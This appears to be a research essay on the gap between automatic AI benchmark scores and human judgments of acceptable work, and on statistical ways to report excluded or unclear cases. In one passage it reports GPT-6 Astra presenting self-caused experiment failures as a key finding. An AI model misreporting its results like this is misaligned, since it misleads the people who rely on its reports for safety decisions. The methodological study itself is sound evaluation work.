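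A small experiment on METR's own software included work that no program could grade. Staff gave three models a handful of real problems from an internal project and scored the solutions as they would a colleague's. On most problems, all three models scored zero or close to it. Outside contractors could solve some of the problems, but took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. One fix took a staff member 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes. Since METR mostly measures task length by contractors' times, a model with a two-hour time horizon may only be able to do tasks that take someone who knows the code 20 minutes.

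Another selection effect in the same paper makes models look less capable. METR calculated the length of most tasks using only the human attempts that succeeded, 286 of about 460. People who failed would often have needed longer, so the estimated lengths are probably too short, especially for the hardest tasks. A model that completes one of these tasks then gets credit for a shorter task than it completed.

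### Evaluations that accept messier work

The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of automatic grading. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and the evaluators compare the results with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

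Some of the early increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from a better setup for the agents, rather than from better models. For the higher score, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do.

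Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI agent that opens the files and judges whether a client would accept them. The Center set the threshold so that the agent's acceptance rate on four older models matched the human graders' rate, then tried the agent on two newer models.

| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
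| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, but it overstated the newer models' success two- to threefold. One project asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice this, which is the kind of work that AI agents are still bad at.

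FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, applies stricter standards to code. On the hardest part of its first version, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison. That is far below the roughly 80% that models had reached on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, but the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading. METR's study better isolates the effect of grading because METR graded the same patches both ways.

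Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. It calls this "still a failed task", because someone would have to find and correct the remaining mistakes. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgment.

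*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another test, which Epoch AI ran in November 2026. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Someone who chose between them by the index would have missed this 17-point difference.

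Epoch AI also selected its test cases, in a way that makes AI look worse. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Counting that task as a complete success would have raised the model's average from 65% on the other 11 tasks to 68% on all 12, and the model would have passed one task instead of none. The results would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often Epoch AI's own employees meet every requirement in one attempt, since METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

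### Does progress on clean tasks carry over?

If automatic scores are too high by a fairly constant amount, they can still be useful for forecasting. METR found some support for this in its time-horizon paper. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. But even the messier tasks were tidy compared with most jobs.

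The maintainers' decisions are weak evidence for the opposite. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates seemed to rise faster than automatic scores. These data are compatible with the two measures rising equally fast and with a widening gap between them.

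A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of score could improve at different times. Suppose acceptable work must meet ten requirements, an automatic test checks only three of them, and a model meets each of the ten independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Passes the test (3 requirements) | Acceptable work (all 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
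| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |

As the chance of meeting each requirement rises from 70% to 80%, the test score gains 17 points and the share of acceptable work gains only eight. From 90% to 95%, the test score gains 13 points and the share of acceptable work gains 25. The test therefore seems to exaggerate progress early on, and it understates progress later. Real requirements aren't independent, and a model may neglect the same one every time. Still, the Remote Labor Index has risen in roughly this way, and the following year showed that its 2.5% in October 2025 was a poor reason to think automation was far off.

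Progress on clean tasks is a poor guide to which messy tasks AI will be able to do next. People who base forecasts on time horizons assume that work which takes people longer is also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance projects, where success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

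### When the grader rejects good work

Automatic graders also make the opposite mistake, since tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI points out. Let t be the share of tasks on which a model's work is acceptable, a the share of unacceptable work that the grader passes, and b the share of acceptable work that it rejects. The score and its error are then:

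score = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

error = score − t = (1 − t)a − tb

The same automatic grader can overstate what weak models can do and understate what strong ones can do. Suppose it passes 30% of unacceptable work and fails 10% of acceptable work. A model that does acceptable work on 30% of tasks would score 48%, which is 18 points too high. One that does acceptable work on 90% of tasks would score 84%, which is six points too low.

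This may explain why two checks of SWE-bench Verified seem to disagree. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. OpenAI's engineers audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in most of them. In the example above, 6% of the weaker model's rejected work is acceptable, compared with 56% of the stronger model's. METR's sample was also small and not random, and one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

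The overstatement won't necessarily disappear as models improve, because the automated judge may pass a larger share of unacceptable work. Rough estimates from the Remote Labor Index suggest that this has happened, apparently because better models produce failures that are harder to recognise. The judge accepted about 3% of the older models' projects, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of their unacceptable work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, of which at most 6.3 percentage points were acceptable to people, so it must have passed at least 12% of the unacceptable work.

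### What follows for estimates of risk

Overstating a model's ability is usually the safer error. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have needed them according to the automatic tests but not according to the maintainers' decisions. Adding safeguards too early costs money and delays a release, but adding them too late could leave a dangerous model unprotected. In a test of dangerous abilities, rejecting work that would succeed is therefore a worse mistake than accepting work that would fail.

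It would also be wrong to reduce every estimate of risk by the gap that METR found. Someone who uses AI to break into a computer network doesn't need clear documentation or maintainable code, so a test of whether the program works may be close to the right measure. In a long fraud against suspicious people, however, one mistake can expose the fraud, and the victims react. Very few of the tasks in METR's time-horizon paper punish single mistakes, and none involve other agents, so success on them probably overstates how well a model would do at such a fraud.

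The larger problem is harm that automatic checks cannot detect. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and the report was complete, but it took a person to notice that the conclusion was wrong. If a laboratory relied on similar reports to decide whether a new model was safe, such an error could lead it to release a dangerous one. A risk estimate based only on automatic scores would not include that possibility.

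## How can a study report its clean cases without hiding the rest?

Researchers can draw conclusions from clean cases without misleading anyone if they report how many cases they left out and how much those cases could change the result. Much of this takes little work if they plan for it, but they can't do it afterwards if they didn't record what they dropped.

### Counting exclusions

Medical researchers have a standard way to count exclusions. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, contains a 30-item checklist and a diagram that follows participants from enrolment to analysis. At each stage, researchers enter how many people dropped out and why, such as declining to take part or no longer responding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that people who drop out after being assigned to a treatment are unlikely to represent everyone in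 the trial.

An AI evaluation could report its exclusions in a similar way. This invented example starts with 1,000 transcripts.

| | Coding | Medicine | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Run crashed | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Raters disagreed | 18 | 24 | 38 |
| Analysed | 570 (95%) | 270 (90%) | 60 (60%) |

Coverage is 90% overall but only 60% for computer security. The crashes removed 2% of each category, so they probably had little effect on the results. The disagreements removed 38% of the security transcripts, so the security results could be far off.

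Zhai and colleagues kept a record of this kind for Humanity's Last Exam. They labeled each of the 689 questions they could not settle with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. They also broke the problems down by subject. Among the questions that failed their first check, more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics were sound, compared with 30% in physics, where most of the other statements remained uncertain.

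Reporting why cases were excluded can also show that the exclusion was avoidable. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and found that, on average, 30% of the features in a large SAE were active no more than 200 times, including 15% that were never active. On texts closer to the training data, only 15% were active no more than 200 times, including 1% that were never active. Many features that looked too rare to study were therefore rare only in the web text.

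Counting the excluded cases takes little work beyond keeping records, but it shows only what share of the collected cases the study covers. It can't show how the excluded cases would have turned out, and it misses cases that nobody collected.

### Drawing the sample first

To estimate what share of an SAE's features they can explain, researchers can draw 100 at random, publish the list, and then try to explain all of them. They should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a detection accuracy below 0.6. If 30 of the 100 explanations fail, the failure rate for the whole SAE is probably between 22% and 40%, however many features it has.

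Failures can easily disappear from such a sample. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for explaining neurons in two image classifiers, using 100 random neurons from each. One method, an AI agent called MAIA, produced no description on its first run for about ten neurons in one classifier and 20 in the other. The researchers ran it again on those neurons. If they had instead replaced those neurons with ones it described on the first run, MAIA would have looked more reliable than it was.

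When each case takes hours of work, as tracing a circuit does, a team might manage only 20 random prompts. If it could explain five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such prompts it could explain would run from about 11% to 47%. That range is wide, but 20 hand-picked prompts would not support any estimate of the share.

Random samples also tend to miss rare features. If one feature in 1,000 responds to requests for help with weapons, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. Researchers who want to find such features have to search for them, and should report them separately from the random sample.

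### Scores for each part of the activation range

After sampling features, researchers also have to choose texts to test them on. EleutherAI samples active excerpts from each decile of activation strength and adds 20 random inactive ones for each feature. Reporting a separate score for each decile shows whether an explanation fails on weak activations, as explanations written from only the strongest examples often do. With ten excerpts per decile, a single feature's score is too imprecise to be useful, since seven correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 89%. An average over 500 features uses 5,000 excerpts per decile, which makes it much more reliable.

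But even these scores can make a label look better than it is, because the test contains a much larger share of active excerpts than ordinary text does. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, and its label fits 90% of active excerpts and 1% of inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, the label is 94.5% accurate. But in 100,000 ordinary excerpts, the label fits 90 active and 999 inactive excerpts, so the feature is active in only about 8% of the excerpts the label fits.

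Tests that use only the strongest examples can't detect this problem because, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out, they measure only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the explanation. A random sample of ordinary inputs would reveal the problem, but it would have to be very large to include enough activating ones.

### Importance sampling

Oikarinen and colleagues needed a cheaper way to test explanations on all kinds of input. Across 50,000 photographs, they measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether each photograph showed what the explanation described. Paying three people to label every photograph for one explanation would have cost about $600. A small random sample would be cheaper, but if the explanation is "lizard" and one photograph in 1,000 shows a lizard, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no lizards.

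They therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative cases more often and then gives them less weight. In the final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), an inexpensive image model called SigLIP guesses which photographs show the concept. A photograph is more likely to enter the sample if both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's guess are far from their averages. The researchers spread a fifth of the probability evenly over all the photographs, so that none has a negligible chance. Each photograph in the sample then gets this weight:

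weight = p / q

Here p is the photograph's chance of selection in a uniform draw and q is its actual chance.

A simplified example shows how the weights work. Suppose SigLIP identifies 500 of the 50,000 photographs as likely to show lizards. Four-fifths of the draws come from those 500, and the rest come from the whole set. Each of the 500 is then about 80 times as likely to enter the sample as in a uniform draw, so it gets a weight of 1/80. Every other photograph is a fifth as likely to enter and gets a weight of 5. A sample of 180 contains about 144 of the likely photographs and 36 others. If 115 of the 144 show lizards and none of the 36 do, the estimated share of lizards is:

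(115 × 1/80 + 0 × 5) / 180 = 0.8%

Without the weights, it would be 64%. Oikarinen and colleagues used weights in the same way to correct their estimates of the correlation.

They also had to account for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. If 5% of photographs show a concept and two of three raters say a particular photograph does, the chance that it does is only 15%. The researchers used probabilities like this instead of majority votes, and based each photograph's starting probability on SigLIP's prediction.

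Importance sampling reduced the number of photographs needed for a given accuracy about 13-fold, and the new way of combining ratings reduced the ratings per photograph about threefold. Testing 1,000 explanations cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for an equally accurate study with uniform sampling and majority votes. The best method, the only one in the comparison designed to perform well across the whole range of activations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest examples.

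Importance sampling works less well when the guide misses cases. If one of the 36 other photographs had shown a lizard, the estimate would have risen from 0.8% to 3.6%. If a company used a probe's scores to choose which conversations people label, the sample would include few of the harmful conversations that the probe misses, and each would have a large effect on the estimate.

The savings may also be smaller for vague concepts. In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues checked their method on neurons with "clear unambiguous concepts such as lizard". Their way of combining ratings treats every disagreement as a rater's mistake, so it can't identify ambiguous photographs.

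### Accuracy at each level of coverage

Some AI systems can leave out cases by declining to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a system answers, and risk, the error rate on those cases. To plot this trade-off, researchers rank a system's answers by its confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area under this curve and the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage.

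*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses such curves to compare measures of a language model's confidence. One measure is the average likelihood of the words in the model's answer, and another comes from asking the model to check its answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. If the model answered 800 of 1,000 questions, it would get 217 wrong instead of 295. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a measure based on the total likelihood of the answer did better, at 37.5%.

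Error rates are not comparable between systems that answer different shares of the questions. Suppose system A answers 60% of questions and gets 10% of those wrong, while system B answers 90% and gets 15% of those wrong. System B might get only 8% wrong if it answered the 60% it was most confident about. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares models trained to abstain with systems that use a confidence threshold, and adjusts the threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

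Researchers can draw the same curve for their own exclusions. For the high-stakes probe described earlier, they could start with the texts that GPT-4o rated most confidently and plot the AUROC as they add texts it rated less confidently. If the AUROC fell steeply, readers would know not to expect the published score on borderline texts. But every case on the curve needs a label, so the method can't cover cases whose correct label nobody knows.

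### Counting unclear cases each way

Raters who have to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" will choose one even when they can't tell. If they can also answer "unclear", researchers can keep those cases and calculate the result in several ways. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) did this for 26 studies of scans for narrowed heart arteries.

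| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting unreadable scans as wrong to avoid overstating accuracy. Ma and colleagues object that this can make a test look worse than it is. If the unreadable results are missing at random among patients with the same true condition, excluding them gives the right sensitivity and specificity. In simulations that met this assumption, with 10% of results missing, counting them as wrong made both figures about 12% too low. However, researchers can seldom check the assumption, so it is safer to report the figures both with unreadable scans excluded and with them counted as wrong.

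Whether to count unclear results matters more when there are many of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* describes scans of 285 blood vessels, 78 of which doctors could not evaluate. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. Negative results were right 95% of the time in both analyses. Someone who only wants to rule out disease can therefore rely on a clear negative, but the scan will often be too unclear to give one.

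Sometimes a case has a clear test result but no confirmed answer to check it against. In a study of scans for appendicitis, 63 of 589 patients had no confirmed diagnosis. The researchers calculated the scans' accuracy as if all 63 had appendicitis, then as if none did.

Recalculating a result with all the unclear cases counted one way, then the other, is a useful check, but it doesn't always give the full range. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 deceptive transcripts and flags 25 of another 50 whose status is unclear. Its detection rate is 70% if all 50 are deceptive and 80% if none are. But the rate is 64% if only the 25 unflagged ones are deceptive, and 84% if only the 25 flagged ones are.

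### An example with Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues certified 1,811 of the exam's 2,500 questions and left 689 uncertain. Suppose a model scores 50% on the certified questions, which is about 906 correct answers. It may have answered none or all of the uncertain questions correctly, so its score on the full exam could be anywhere from 36% (906 of 2,500) to 64% (1,595 of 2,500).

Experts can narrow this range by reviewing 100 of the uncertain questions, chosen at random. If they settle all 100 and find that the model answered 30 correctly, it probably answered between 22% and 40% of all 689 uncertain questions correctly, which puts its full score between 42% and 47%. If they can settle only 80, and the model answered 24 of those correctly, it could have answered anywhere from 24 to 44 of the 100 correctly. Allowing for sampling error as well puts its full score between 41% and 51%.

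| Basis for the score | Score |
|---|---|
| Certified questions only | 50% |
| All questions, with nothing assumed about the uncertain ones | 36% to 64% |
| All questions, after experts settle 100 of 100 | 42% to 47% |
| All questions, after experts settle 80 of 100 | 41% to 51% |

The 50% figure is accurate for the certified questions but probably too high for the exam as a whole. The review would be expensive, because one group of experts has already failed to resolve these questions. Reviewing 400 questions instead of 100 would reduce the uncertainty from the random draw by more than half but would not help with questions that even specialists cannot settle. If the experts find that a question has no valid answer, they should remove it and report how many they removed.

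### Choosing the rule in advance

Researchers are right to exclude a case when it can't provide evidence about what they want to measure, such as when a crash leaves no answer to grade or the answer key is plainly wrong. It should be possible to identify such cases without knowing how the model did on them, because checking only the model's failures leaves in broken tasks that the model was wrongly marked as passing.

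A preregistered rule is one that researchers publish before they see the results. Under the CONSORT guidelines, trial reports should define who is included in each analysis and state which analyses were planned in advance. The distinction matters because researchers can often exclude cases in many reasonable ways. Suppose a team compares two equally good models under ten different exclusion rules, each with a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant difference by luck. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be about 40%. In practice it would be lower, because the rules would keep many of the same cases.

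Medical studies give only weak evidence about how large this effect is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that diagnostic odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when researchers chose a test's threshold after seeing the data. The 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.9 includes 1, which would mean no effect, and choosing a threshold isn't quite the same as choosing which cases to exclude.

Preregistration prevents researchers from picking an exclusion rule because they like its result, but it doesn't make the rule a good one. A rule that drops every transcript raters disagree about removes the same transcripts whether the team writes it before or after the study. The team would still need to report how many transcripts it dropped and examine a random sample of them.

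An exclusion rule written in advance can't cover every problem. If a grader turns out to reject correct answers, keeping the affected tasks just because the rule didn't cover them would make the score less accurate. Someone who hasn't seen the models' results should decide which tasks to remove, and the team should publish the scores with and without them.
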